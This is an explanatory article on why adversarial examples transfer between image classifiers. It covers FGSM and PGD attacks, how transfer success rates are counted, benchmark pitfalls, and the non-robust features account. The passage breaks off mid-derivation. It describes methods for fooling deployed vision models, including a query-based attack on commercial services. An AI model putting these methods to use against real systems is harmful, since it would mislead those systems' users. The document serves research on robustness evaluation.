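# Why adversarial examples transfer between neural networks, and how training methods are tested for features that resist them

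## What is a transferred adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered within a small fixed limit so that a classifier mislabels it. It transfers when another classifier that was not used to make it also mislabels it. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) formally defines transfer as the same altered image making both a source model $f_s$ and a different target model $f_t$ give wrong labels. Many papers call these models the "surrogate" and the "victim". Transfer matters for security because the attacker needs neither the target's weights nor any output from it. It is also odd, because two networks that start from different random weights have no obvious reason to fail on the same altered image.

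### Classifiers, losses and input gradients

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and returns one score per class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the most probable class is the prediction. During training, the loss measures how wrong a prediction is. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Cross-entropy is about 0.05 when that probability is 95 per cent and about 3 when it is 5 per cent. Backpropagation works backwards through the layers to calculate how the loss changes with each weight, and training then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

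An attacker can run the same calculation with the weights held fixed and extend it back to the pixels. This gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, which has one number for each pixel value. Raising a pixel value increases the loss if its number is positive, and lowering it increases the loss if its number is negative.

Most of the relevant experiments on training methods use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of very small photographs that Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton drew from a collection of 80 million tiny images. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with red, green and blue values for each pixel, so a classifier receives 3,072 numbers. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images of the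 same size but 100 classes, with 500 training and 100 test images per class. Its classes also fall into 20 groups, such as trees, which contains maple, oak, palm, pine and willow. The earliest work on transfer mostly used MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels.

### The perturbation budget, FGSM and PGD

The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, specifies how small the change to an image must be. It usually limits the largest change to any single pixel value, measured by the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Pixel values are commonly stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 levels, about 3 per cent of the range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used this budget on CIFAR-10 in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They meant the limit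 to capture which images look alike to a person, but acknowledged that better notions of visual similarity were still to come.

The simplest attack within such a budget is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the model's weights. The attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry because the $\ell_\infty$ limit lets every pixel change by the maximum amount at once.

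In a toy example, an "image" has three pixel values, (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), and a classifier computes the score $2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3 - 1.1$ and outputs "cat" when the score is positive. The score is 0.10, so the output is "cat", which we assume is correct. With the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, the loss is 0.64 and its gradient with respect to the pixels is about (−0.95, 1.43, −0.48). FGSM shifts each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign, here (−, +, −). With $\epsilon$ = 8/255, or about 0.031, the result is (0.469, 0.231, 0.769). The score drops to −0.09, the loss rises to 0.74 and the classifier no longer outputs "cat".

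One step relies on the gradient at the original image, which may be a poor guide further out. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ clips any pixel value outside the budget back to its edge. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within the budget. Their CIFAR-10 training used 7 steps of 2 pixel levels each, and their hardest PGD test used 20 steps. Runs from different starting points ended at similar loss values, so they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture concerns the model whose gradients the attacker follows, and it does not imply that the resulting example will fool a different model.

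### What the attacker has to know

FGSM and PGD both need gradients, and attacks differ in where the attacker gets them, or what the attacker uses instead.

| Attack | What the attacker uses of the target | How the attacker proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, architecture and gradients | Runs FGSM or PGD on the target itself |
| Query-based, with scores | The scores the target returns for chosen inputs | Searches for changes that move the scores the wrong way |
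| Query-based, with labels | Only the predicted label | Searches by trial, guided by whether the label changes |
| Transferred | Nothing while making the attack | Runs the attack on a source model and submits the result unchanged |

The division follows *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which groups everything except the white-box case as "black-box". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses the term in much the same way, for an attacker who knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it. An attack labelled "black-box" may therefore be a transferred one or not.

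A transferred attack still requires some knowledge, since the source model has to come from somewhere. NIST calls an attack "gray-box" when the attacker knows, say, the architecture but not the weights, or has data distributed like the training data. Much laboratory work on transfer is closer to this than to an attack with no knowledge. Mądry and colleagues, for instance, attacked their CIFAR-10 network with examples made on an independently trained copy of it. A real attacker's source model may resemble the target much less.

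### How researchers found transfer

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. They used a general-purpose optimiser, with no preset limit on the size of the change, to make it as small as possible while the network still gave the wrong label and the pixel values stayed in their legal range. For every image they tried, it found a barely visible change that worked. They then tested the altered images of digits on other networks.

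Some of the altered digits also fooled other networks, but the proportion depended heavily on which network they were made on and which they were tested on. Examples made on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units fooled a network with two hidden layers of 100 units 20.3 per cent of the time, while examples made on the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6 per cent of the time.

Shared training data could have explained the transfer, so Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Examples made on a network from one half caused errors of 5.1 to 8.2 per cent on networks from the other half. Random noise of similar size gave 2.2 to 2.6 per cent, hardly more than the networks' error on clean images. When the researchers enlarged the same perturbations from an average size of about 0.06 to 0.1, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1,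 the errors across halves rose to between 22 and 50 per cent, while noise of the new size still gave less than 3 per cent. The low initial rates are probably due in part to the search, which stopped as soon as the source network misclassified the image. The resulting perturbations changed images in a direction that harmed both networks, but were usually too small to cause errors on the second.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare yet lie close to nearly every image, as rational numbers lie among the reals. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues objected that this makes transfer harder to understand, because there is no obvious reason why two very irregular functions should have faults in the same places.

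Their own account started from the opposite premise, that networks behave almost linearly. In a linear classifier with $n$ inputs whose weights have an average magnitude $m$, a perturbation of $\epsilon$ per input, with signs matched to the weights, shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. The limit on each pixel stays the same while the total grows with the number of pixels. In the toy case above, three weights gave a shift of 0.19. With 3,072 inputs and weights of magnitude 2 throughout, the same 8/255 would shift the score by about 193, whereas changes of that size with random signs would mostly cancel and typically shift it by 3 or 4. Real networks bend, but their builders choose units such as the ReLU (which passes positive values on and sets negative ones to zero) partly because near-linear behaviour makes training easy. If the account is right, a single step along the gradient should do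 great damage, and it did. On preprocessed CIFAR-10 images, FGSM with $\epsilon$ = 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15 per cent in a convolutional network. (The preprocessing changed the pixel scale, so that 0.1 does not compare directly with 8/255.)

Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image along its fast gradient sign method (FGSM) direction and found that it was misclassified over a long, unbroken stretch. Adversarial examples can therefore transfer without two models having tiny pockets of error in the same place. A perturbation only has to be large enough and point roughly the same way as the target model's gradient. To explain why different models' gradients would agree, the researchers proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce.

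Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear account by making adversarial examples on a deep network and running them through two shallow models. One was a softmax classifier, which is linear up to its last step, and the other was an RBF network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point. Among the images that both models in a pair got wrong, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6 per cent of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3 per cent of the time. The gap favours the linear account. The RBF network's rate is harder to explain, because guessing among the nine wrong digits would match far less often. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that the RBF network is itself partly linear, but the resemblance between some digits would explain it equally well. They claimed to explain a significant share of transfer, but not all of it.

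Later measurements contradict the strict form of the claim, that a single linear piece covers both an image and its FGSM counterpart. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the two images lie in different regions, with more region boundaries along the FGSM direction than along random ones. But a function made of many short linear pieces can still be nearly linear, and FGSM only needs the gradient at the image to predict roughly how the loss changes within the perturbation budget.

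Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, asked whether transfer depended on neural networks at all. They trained five kinds of classifier on MNIST: deep networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. For transfer within a kind, they trained five models of each on separate sets of 10,000 images. Logistic regression models fooled one another more than 94 per cent of the time and deep networks at least 49 per cent. For transfer between kinds, they trained one model of each on the full 50,000 images. A support vector machine then mislabelled 91.43 per cent of the examples made on logistic regression, and a decision tree 87.42 per cent. (A later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), adds transfer between models that do different tasks, such as segmenting an image and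 detecting objects in it.)

Papernot and colleagues also attacked digit classifiers that they had trained on Amazon's and Google's commercial services. They queried each classifier 800 times to train a local imitation of it, then used the imitation to make adversarial examples. Amazon's classifier mislabelled 96.19 per cent of these examples and Google's mislabelled 88.94 per cent. The attack used queries as well as transfer, so it is not a transferred attack in the strict sense of the table.

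The high rates were measured on small models that are now a decade old. The budgets for the deep networks and logistic regression were also large, at 0.25 to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, or eight to ten times 8/255. MNIST tolerates such budgets because its pixels are nearly all black or white. Transfer also occurs in later tests, but its rate varies between models. Wang and colleagues tested 1,000 larger photographs with a budget of 16/255. FGSM examples made on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 54.6 per cent of the time. They fooled ViT, a vision transformer, 11.9 per cent of the time. Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches. Papers differ in what these percentages count, which limits how far they can be compared.

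### Two training methods and two questions

All these results came mainly from standard training, which uses backpropagation to lower the average loss on unperturbed images. Nothing in that objective concerns what the model does a few pixel levels away from them. Adversarial training instead computes adversarial examples against the model as it learns and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those. Mądry and colleagues write it as a search for the weights with the smallest worst-case loss, where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations $\delta$ within the budget and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the data:

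$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Why attacks transfer is still an open question. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that they transfer because different models are all nearly linear. Later work suggests that models may all learn the same non-robust features from the data, which are patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.

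A model that resists a transferred attack may not have learned stable features. In the comparison between kinds of classifier by Papernot and colleagues, the deep network was the hardest target. Its error was only 0.82 per cent on examples made on one of the other kinds, but 38.27 per cent, its highest in that comparison, on examples made on a deep network. In the experiment within kinds, which had a slightly larger budget and smaller training sets, deep networks fooled one another at least 49 per cent of the time, and FGSM examples computed on a deep network fooled that same network almost every time. The deep network probably withstood attacks made on the other classifiers largely because it relied on different features from theirs. An attack made on a deep network could still disturb those features.

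## How is the success of a transferred attack measured?

A transfer success rate depends on the source model, the target model, the attack, the set of images and the rule for counting successes. In Papernot and colleagues' comparison, for example, the deep network resisted examples made on one source model far better than those made on another. Papers differ on all five, and the same experiment can give a rate of 34 per cent or 48 per cent depending only on the counting rule.

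### The experiment, step by step

A researcher testing whether a training method helps first chooses the target models, one trained with that method and an ordinary one for comparison. The choice of source models, on which the adversarial examples are made, matters just as much. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out that the success of a transferred attack depends heavily on how similar the source and target are. A fair test therefore needs several sources, including a same-method source (a separate model trained in the same way as the target) and some models with defences of their own. Using only the most resistant defended model is not enough, because *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports that a defended CIFAR-10 model's resistance to white-box attacks had no significant effect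 on how well the examples made on it transferred.

The researcher then picks test images, usually ones that the models classify correctly before the attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), for example, uses 500 samples that every source and target model classifies correctly.

The main alternative to the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the $\ell_2$ norm, which limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can concentrate the whole allowed change on a few pixels. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ size of 1.74. A budget of $\epsilon = 0.5$ would therefore be very large under $\ell_\infty$ but fairly small under $\ell_2$.

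The attack then runs on the source model alone. Its step size, number of steps, starting point and stopping rule all affect the result. An attack that stops as soon as the source model misclassifies the input, like Szegedy and colleagues' search, may transfer less.

The attacker now submits the altered image to the target without adjusting it further, but the target may resize and crop it, as deployed classifiers often do. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, found that several earlier tests had skipped this step. When they restored it, the targets' average accuracy on adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 rose from 86.16 to 87.79 per cent. Wang and colleagues recommend saving each adversarial example as an ordinary image file before testing it, because a real attacker usually submits such a file, which cannot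 store the fractional pixel values that a laboratory program can produce.

Finally, the researcher counts the target's errors and enters the result in a table with a row for each source and a column for each target. The rows below come from Li and colleagues' benchmark, TA-Bench, which uses ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet-50, VGG-19 and Inception v3 are convolutional networks, and the other three are vision transformers. Each figure is the percentage of images that the target misclassified under one of the benchmark's stronger attacks, with a budget of 8/255.

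| Source | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | Inception v3 | ViT-B | BEiT-B | Swin-B | Average of nine targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 97.3 | 92.1 | 51.7 | 63.2 | 52.3 | 68.0 |
| ViT-B | 70.0 | 71.7 | 63.6 | – | 84.4 | 76.7 | 71.2 |

ResNet-50 looks like a much better source than ViT-B when the only targets are VGG-19 and Inception v3, but ViT-B has the higher average over nine targets. Each average leaves out the source model itself, so the two averages cover different targets. On the eight targets they share, ViT-B's lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 1.3.

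The average should leave out results where the source and target are the same model, because these are white-box results. They make up a large share of the results in some studies. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical images, the source is the target in 980 of the 3,500 combinations of dataset, budget, attack, source and target. Wang and colleagues average over 13 models, including the ResNet-50 that they attacked directly. Their average for FGSM (30.3 per cent) is only slightly higher than for I-FGSM (27.7 per cent), which applies FGSM in many small steps and is equivalent to PGD without the random start. But I-FGSM fooled ResNet-50 itself 99.6 per cent of the time, and FGSM only 49.2 per cent. Without ResNet-50, the averages are 28.7 per cent for FGSM and 21.7 per cent for I-FGSM.

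An average over sources also hides the most effective one, which a determined attacker would look for. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) therefore adds a worst case for each target, using whichever other detector in the pool is the most effective source. A stricter version excludes sources built on the same underlying network as the target.

### What to divide by

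Suppose a researcher tests an attack on 1,000 images. Before the attack, the target model classifies 900 correctly, and the source model also classifies 870 of those correctly. On those 870 images, the attack fools the source on 600, the target on 300, and both on 290. It also fools the target on 10 of the 30 images that only the target classified correctly. We assume the 100 images the target misclassified before the attack stay misclassified.

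Most papers calculate a success rate of the form

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \mathbf{1}\left[f_t(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the target mislabels the altered image and 0 if it does not. They disagree about $S$, the set of images that count.

| Images that count | Target errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Those that both models had right | 300 of 870 | 34.5% |
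| Those that the target had right | 310 of 900 | 34.4% |
| Those on which the attack fooled the source | 290 of 600 | 48.3% |
| All images | 410 of 1,000 | 41.0% |

*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of the first rule, with images that four convolutional networks all classify correctly. The study of deepfake detectors uses the second rule. Gu and colleagues call the third, the "fooling rate", the most popular measure. It fits their definition of transfer, which requires the example to have fooled the source. Wang and colleagues give the formula for the fourth, which does not exclude images that the target already misclassified.

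The third rule suits a study of whether two models share weaknesses, but it is a poor measure of an attack's strength, because an attack that fools the source on only 10 images and the target on 9 of those scores 90 per cent. The fourth rule gives the error rate that a user of the target would see, but it includes errors the target made before the attack, which account for 10 of the 41 percentage points in the example.

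Errors that a model makes without any attack can account for its entire reported "success rate". Zhao and colleagues used images that were all easy for their four convolutional networks, but not for the defended models they also tested. One adversarially trained network had a clean accuracy of 77.8 per cent on these images, so it misclassified 22.2 per cent with no attack. The reported success rate for PGD on that network is 22.1 per cent. For a second network, the clean error and the PGD figure are both 18.6 per cent, so the transferred attack had almost no effect on either network's error rate. A third network, trained against $\ell_2$ perturbations, had a similar clean error to the first (23.0 per cent) but reached 61.2 per cent under PGD, so the attack caused most of the errors there.

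Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained target similarly has an error rate of 39.7 per cent under I-FGSM and only a few points higher under many far stronger attacks. This suggests that the model would misclassify most of these images even without an attack. Their tables omit its error rate on unaltered images, so readers cannot subtract that rate to find how much error the attacks added.

Unequal clean accuracy is a particular problem when comparing training methods, because a new method often lowers accuracy. Suppose a standard model has 95 per cent clean accuracy, and a transferred attack fools it on 30 per cent of the images it had right. Its total error is 33.5 per cent. A second model has 75 per cent clean accuracy, and the attack fools it on 15 per cent of the images it had right, for a total error of about 36 per cent. The second model has the higher total error even though the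 attack fools it half as often on images it had right. That lower rate may still overstate its robustness, because the 75 per cent of images it gets right are probably the easier ones. Testing only on images that all the models get right means they are compared on the same images, but it leaves out the hard ones, and more of them as the number of models grows.

Li and colleagues report the accuracy that remains after the attack, rather than the success rate, for a related reason. A fair success rate would need images that every target classifies correctly before the attack, so they would have to choose the images again each time they added a target. Remaining accuracy and success rate add up to 100 per cent for their ten main models, which all classified the chosen images correctly. The two may not add up to 100 per cent for a target added later, because it may misclassify some of those images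 even without an attack.

Sometimes researchers cannot use the true label to measure success. Google's commercial image service has its own set of labels, so Zhao and colleagues counted an attack on it as successful if the service's top label for the altered image differed from its top label for the original. By that definition, the service's accuracy on the original images is 100 per cent, even if it mislabels some of them.

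All these measures count only whether each image fools the target. Gu and colleagues also describe finer measures. One is the rank of the correct class in the target's output after the attack, which shows whether that class stayed near the top or fell far down the list. Another divides the change that the transferred attack causes in the target's output by the change that a white-box attack on the same target causes. A low ratio means that the target is vulnerable but the transferred attack missed the weakness. The ratio can be high even when both changes are small, so it has to be read alongside the white-box result.

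### Untargeted and targeted attacks

The counts so far are for untargeted attacks, which succeed if the target gives any wrong label. They do not show whether the source and target gave the same wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class $y^t$ beforehand and succeeds only if $f_t(x^{adv}) = y^t$. Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer. Zhao and colleagues tested three attacks that use momentum, meaning that each step also follows the gradients of earlier steps. The untargeted versions, made on ResNet-50, fooled DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, between 85.7 and 92.1 per cent of the time. In the targeted tests, two of the three attacks had success rates below 3 per cent, and the best averaged 9.4 per cent.

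The two goals can also rank attacks differently. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark an attack called OPS, which randomly perturbs the source and transforms the image, has an untargeted average of 91.2 per cent. L2T, which learns which image transformations to combine, has 76.4 per cent. With a chosen wrong label L2T leads by 56.6 per cent to 37.7 per cent. BFA, which attacks the source's internal features, falls from 71.6 to 4.3 per cent. (The targeted runs had 300 steps and the untargeted ones 10, so the number of steps does not explain the drop.)

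One advantage of targeted counts is that they contain almost no prior error, because an ordinary mistake rarely lands on the chosen class. On the adversarially trained target where untargeted "success" was about 40 per cent, every targeted attack scored 0.3 per cent or less except OPS, which scored 45.2 per cent. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* uses targeted attacks partly for a similar reason, to control for the bias of the untargeted goal. It runs them at the customary 16/255 and again at 4/255, a test it describes as overly strict.

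### Settings that reverse a ranking

Three large benchmarks have rerun published attacks under common conditions, all on ImageNet photographs. They revealed faults in comparisons between attacks that would also undermine comparisons between methods of training target models, although none of the benchmarks was designed to compare those methods.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
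|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 23 | More than 30 | More than 100 |
| Images | 5,000, right for four networks | 5,000, right for ten models | 1,000 |
| Budget ($\ell_\infty$) | 16/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
| Steps | 10 or 50, by type of attack | 100 | 10 untargeted, 300 targeted |
| Targets | Five undefended models, 11 defences | Ten models, then 15 more | Eight undefended models, five defences |

The most common fault is comparing attacks that use different amounts of computation. Several attacks make random copies of the image at each step, by resizing it or adding noise, and average the gradients over the copies. Using more copies makes the attack stronger. With Inception v3 as the source and ResNet-50 as the target, Zhao and colleagues found that VT, a 2021 attack with 20 noisy copies, succeeded 68.62 per cent of the time. DI, a 2019 attack that resizes and pads the image, succeeded 65.38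 per cent of the time with its usual single copy and 76.46 per cent with 20. When all five attacks of this type used five copies each, the oldest two (DI and TI, which shifts the image) did best and the recent Admix, which blends in other pictures, did worst.

Li and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. For VT and two other attacks, they built baselines that used the same kind of random copies and the same number of gradient calculations but left out the idea each paper had presented as its contribution. Each baseline was stronger than the attack it was based on, so most of the published gains probably came from averaging over the copies.

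In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, too, the older idea beats Admix once it gets more computation. DI averages only 49.6 per cent to Admix's 56.6, but DEM, which is close to DI with several copies, averages 68.1. Wang and colleagues note that several later attacks of this type fail to beat DEM, and that some attacks based on better gradients fail to beat VMI-FGSM, which is VT with momentum. VMI-FGSM averages 52.7 per cent, while the later AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM average 36.3 and 39.9. But there has been progress as well, since MEF, which looks for altered images in a region where the loss is high and flat, averages 77.5 per cent.

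The number of steps can also determine which attack looks better. Zhao and colleagues found that momentum attacks reached their best transfer within 10 steps and sometimes got worse after that, while other iterative attacks were still improving. Momentum attacks therefore have an advantage in a 10-step test but may be at a disadvantage in a 50-step test. Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of steps to show whether an attack had stopped improving or passed its peak.

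A weak basic attack can exaggerate or hide an improvement. Li and colleagues compared four ways of retraining a ResNet-50 source, first with I-FGSM and then with a stronger attack that combines momentum with several random changes to the image. The table gives the target models' average accuracy in per cent, so lower figures mean better transfer.

| Retraining of the source | With I-FGSM | With the stronger attack |
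|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | 35.7 |
| RFA (adversarial training) | 47.5 | 43.0 |
| DRA (fine-tuning to push examples away from the distribution of ordinary images) | 48.6 | 51.1 |
| MoreBayesian (fine-tuning to get a range of possible weights) | 63.4 | 27.1 |
| LGV (fine-tuning at a high learning rate, keeping many versions) | 74.8 | 31.8 |

RFA and DRA work best with I-FGSM. With the stronger attack, both do worse than an unmodified source model and worse than the other two methods. A paper that tested only I-FGSM would have drawn the wrong conclusion about a competent attacker.

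The budget can also change which target looks more robust. One model might misclassify 30 per cent of images at 4/255 and 60 per cent at 16/255, while another misclassifies 10 per cent and 90 per cent. The second looks more robust at the smaller budget, and the first at the larger. Large budgets can also push success rates so close to 100 per cent that attacks are hard to tell apart. At 16/255, five of the attacks tested by Zhao and colleagues succeeded on DenseNet-121 between 99.0 and 99.6 per cent of the time, using a different model as the source. On a vision transformer, the same five ranged from 36.9 to 82.1 per cent. Attacks with the same $\ell_\infty$ budget can also differ in how visible their changes are. By five measures of image quality, almost all 23 attacks altered the images more noticeably than PGD did. Ten graduate students who judged 3,000 pairs of images also found that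 the attacks differed in visibility.

Chance affects the results less than these settings do, at least for a fixed pair of models. Zhao and colleagues repeated their tests of 23 attacks five times on 1,000 images. Sixteen attacks contain no randomness and gave identical results each time, and the success rates of the other seven had standard deviations of at most 1.3 percentage points. None of the original papers on these attacks had included a statistical analysis. But the repeats reused the same trained networks, so they did not measure how much results would change if the source or target were retrained from different random weights, and a claim about a training method depends on that variation. The choice of images adds further uncertainty. A success rate near 50 per cent has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 3 percentage points on 1,000 images, and about 10 on the 100 images that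 Zhao and colleagues sent to Google for each attack.

Careful benchmarks can produce different figures for what looks like the same test. Two of them ran the basic momentum attack on ResNet-50 in 10 steps at 16/255. The attack fooled VGG-19 78.1 per cent of the time in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, and the similar VGG-16 57.9 per cent of the time in Wang and colleagues'. The benchmarks used different images and may have used different published weights. Wang and colleagues note that a widely used software library has replaced its ResNet weights with more robust ones, so "ResNet-50" can mean more than one model.

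### What a paper should report

Petrov and Hospedales criticised how researchers assessed transfer in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019). Their remedy was to choose strong attack parameters, clip the perturbations to an $\ell_\infty$ limit and measure how similar the altered image was to the original. The later benchmarks show that a paper also has to give enough detail for readers to recalculate its rates and repeat its attack.

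Seven counts for each source and target are enough to work out every rate in the example above:

- images tested (1,000);
- images that the target had right before the attack (900);
- images that both models had right (870);
- images among those 870 on which the attack fooled the source (600);
- images among the 870 on which it fooled the target (300);
- images among the 870 on which it fooled both (290);
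- images on which it fooled the target among all those that the target had right (310).

The total error after the attack should be reported alongside these figures, because a network sometimes correctly classifies an altered image that it got wrong before the attack. After one of Zhao and colleagues' attacks, an adversarially trained network misclassified 21.7 per cent of the images, slightly fewer than when they were unaltered.

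A paper should state whether the attack was targeted and give its norm, budget, step size, starting point and number of gradients calculated per step. It should show results at several budgets and numbers of steps. It should also give each model's exact weights or training recipe, clean accuracy and any resizing or cropping. A comparison of training methods needs several independently trained models for each method, with the spread between them, and a white-box result for every target at the same budget. The paper should also include the full source-by-target table, because an average doesn't show which sources the target failed to resist.

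## Do different models rely on the same fragile patterns in the data?

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to the near-linear behaviour of networks trained on the same task. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues attributed it instead to the data. They argued that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label well, so every classifier trained on the photographs learns to use them, and an attacker can fool all these classifiers by altering the patterns. Later experiments on CIFAR-10 mostly support this for standard attacks at the usual perturbation sizes. They also show that some adversarial examples exploit a flaw in a single model and hardly transfer.

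### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. Their definitions cover two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and they scale every feature to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

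$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \geq \rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it still correlates with the label after the worst perturbation $\delta$ in the allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second even for $\gamma = 0$, so an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

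For example, suppose two patterns separate cats (+1) from dogs (−1) in images of CIFAR size, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The first is a patch of 100 values that are 0.2 brighter than average in cats and 0.2 darker in dogs. The second is a faint texture that shifts all 3,072 values by 0.01 each, up or down in a fixed arrangement for cats and the opposite way for dogs. Every value also has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Adding up the values in each pattern, with signs that match the pattern for cats, gives two features that predict the label almost perfectly, with $\rho$ about 1.00 for the patch and 0.98 for the texture. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can reduce $\rho$ only to 0.84 for the patch but to −2.1 for the texture, because the attacker can move each value about three times as far as the texture does.

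Standard training does not favour robust features over fragile ones. In the simplest version of the model that Ilyas and colleagues use, a classifier takes a weighted sum of features, and its loss depends only on how well that sum correlates with the label on ordinary images. The classifier may even put most of its weight on a fragile feature. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two Gaussian classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$, for which the best classifier is $\mathrm{sign}(x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu)$. If the directions are independent, the weight on each direction is the class mean divided by the variance in that direction. Suppose the class means are ±1 in a direction with standard deviation 1, and ±0.1 in a direction with standard deviation 0.05. The weights are then 1 and 40. Moving an average image by 0.125 in the second direction brings it to the boundary between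 the classes, while in the first direction it would have to move by 5.

The texture is a property of the images, so two models trained on separate samples of them should both learn it. That would explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw some transfer between digit classifiers trained on different halves of MNIST. On this account, an attack transfers if it alters non-robust features that the source and target models use in a similar way.

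### Training on images that look mislabelled

To test whether adversarial perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a new model on labels that only the perturbations could justify. The experiment had four steps:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the standard way.
2. Choose a wrong class for each training image and run a targeted PGD attack that makes the ResNet-50 predict it. The attack took 100 steps within an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.
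3. Label the altered image with the wrong class, so that a picture of a cat that the model takes for a dog becomes a training example of a dog.
4. Train a new model from scratch on these images and test it on the ordinary test images with their correct labels.

The researchers chose the wrong class either at random or by a fixed rule that moved every label to the next class. The fixed rule is the harder test because it makes the visible content of an image consistently predict the wrong label, so a model that learned to recognise the visible animals and vehicles would get nearly every test image wrong. As a control, they repeated the experiment with an adversarially trained network in place of the standard ResNet-50.

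| Labels in the new training set | Test accuracy, images altered with a standard model | Test accuracy, images altered with an adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Random class | 63.3% | 25.2% |
| Next class | 43.7% | 5.8% |

A model that had seen only images that looked mislabelled classified more than four in ten ordinary images correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for ordinary training. When Ilyas and colleagues marked the same model by the shifted labels, it scored only 16.2 per cent, so it had relied more on the perturbations than on the visible content. The control model relied more on the visible content and scored 65.5 per cent on the shifted labels. The perturbations in its training images rarely changed the adversarially trained network's prediction, so they added little that pointed to the new label.

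Simple arithmetic shows how a model can learn from such a set. Take two classes, pixel values centred on zero, and a linear source model with weights $w$. The attacker gives image $x_i$ a random label $t_i$ of +1 or −1 and adds $\epsilon\, t_i\, \mathrm{sign}(w)$. If the new model simply averages each altered image multiplied by its label, its weights are

$$w' = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i x_i + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(w)$$

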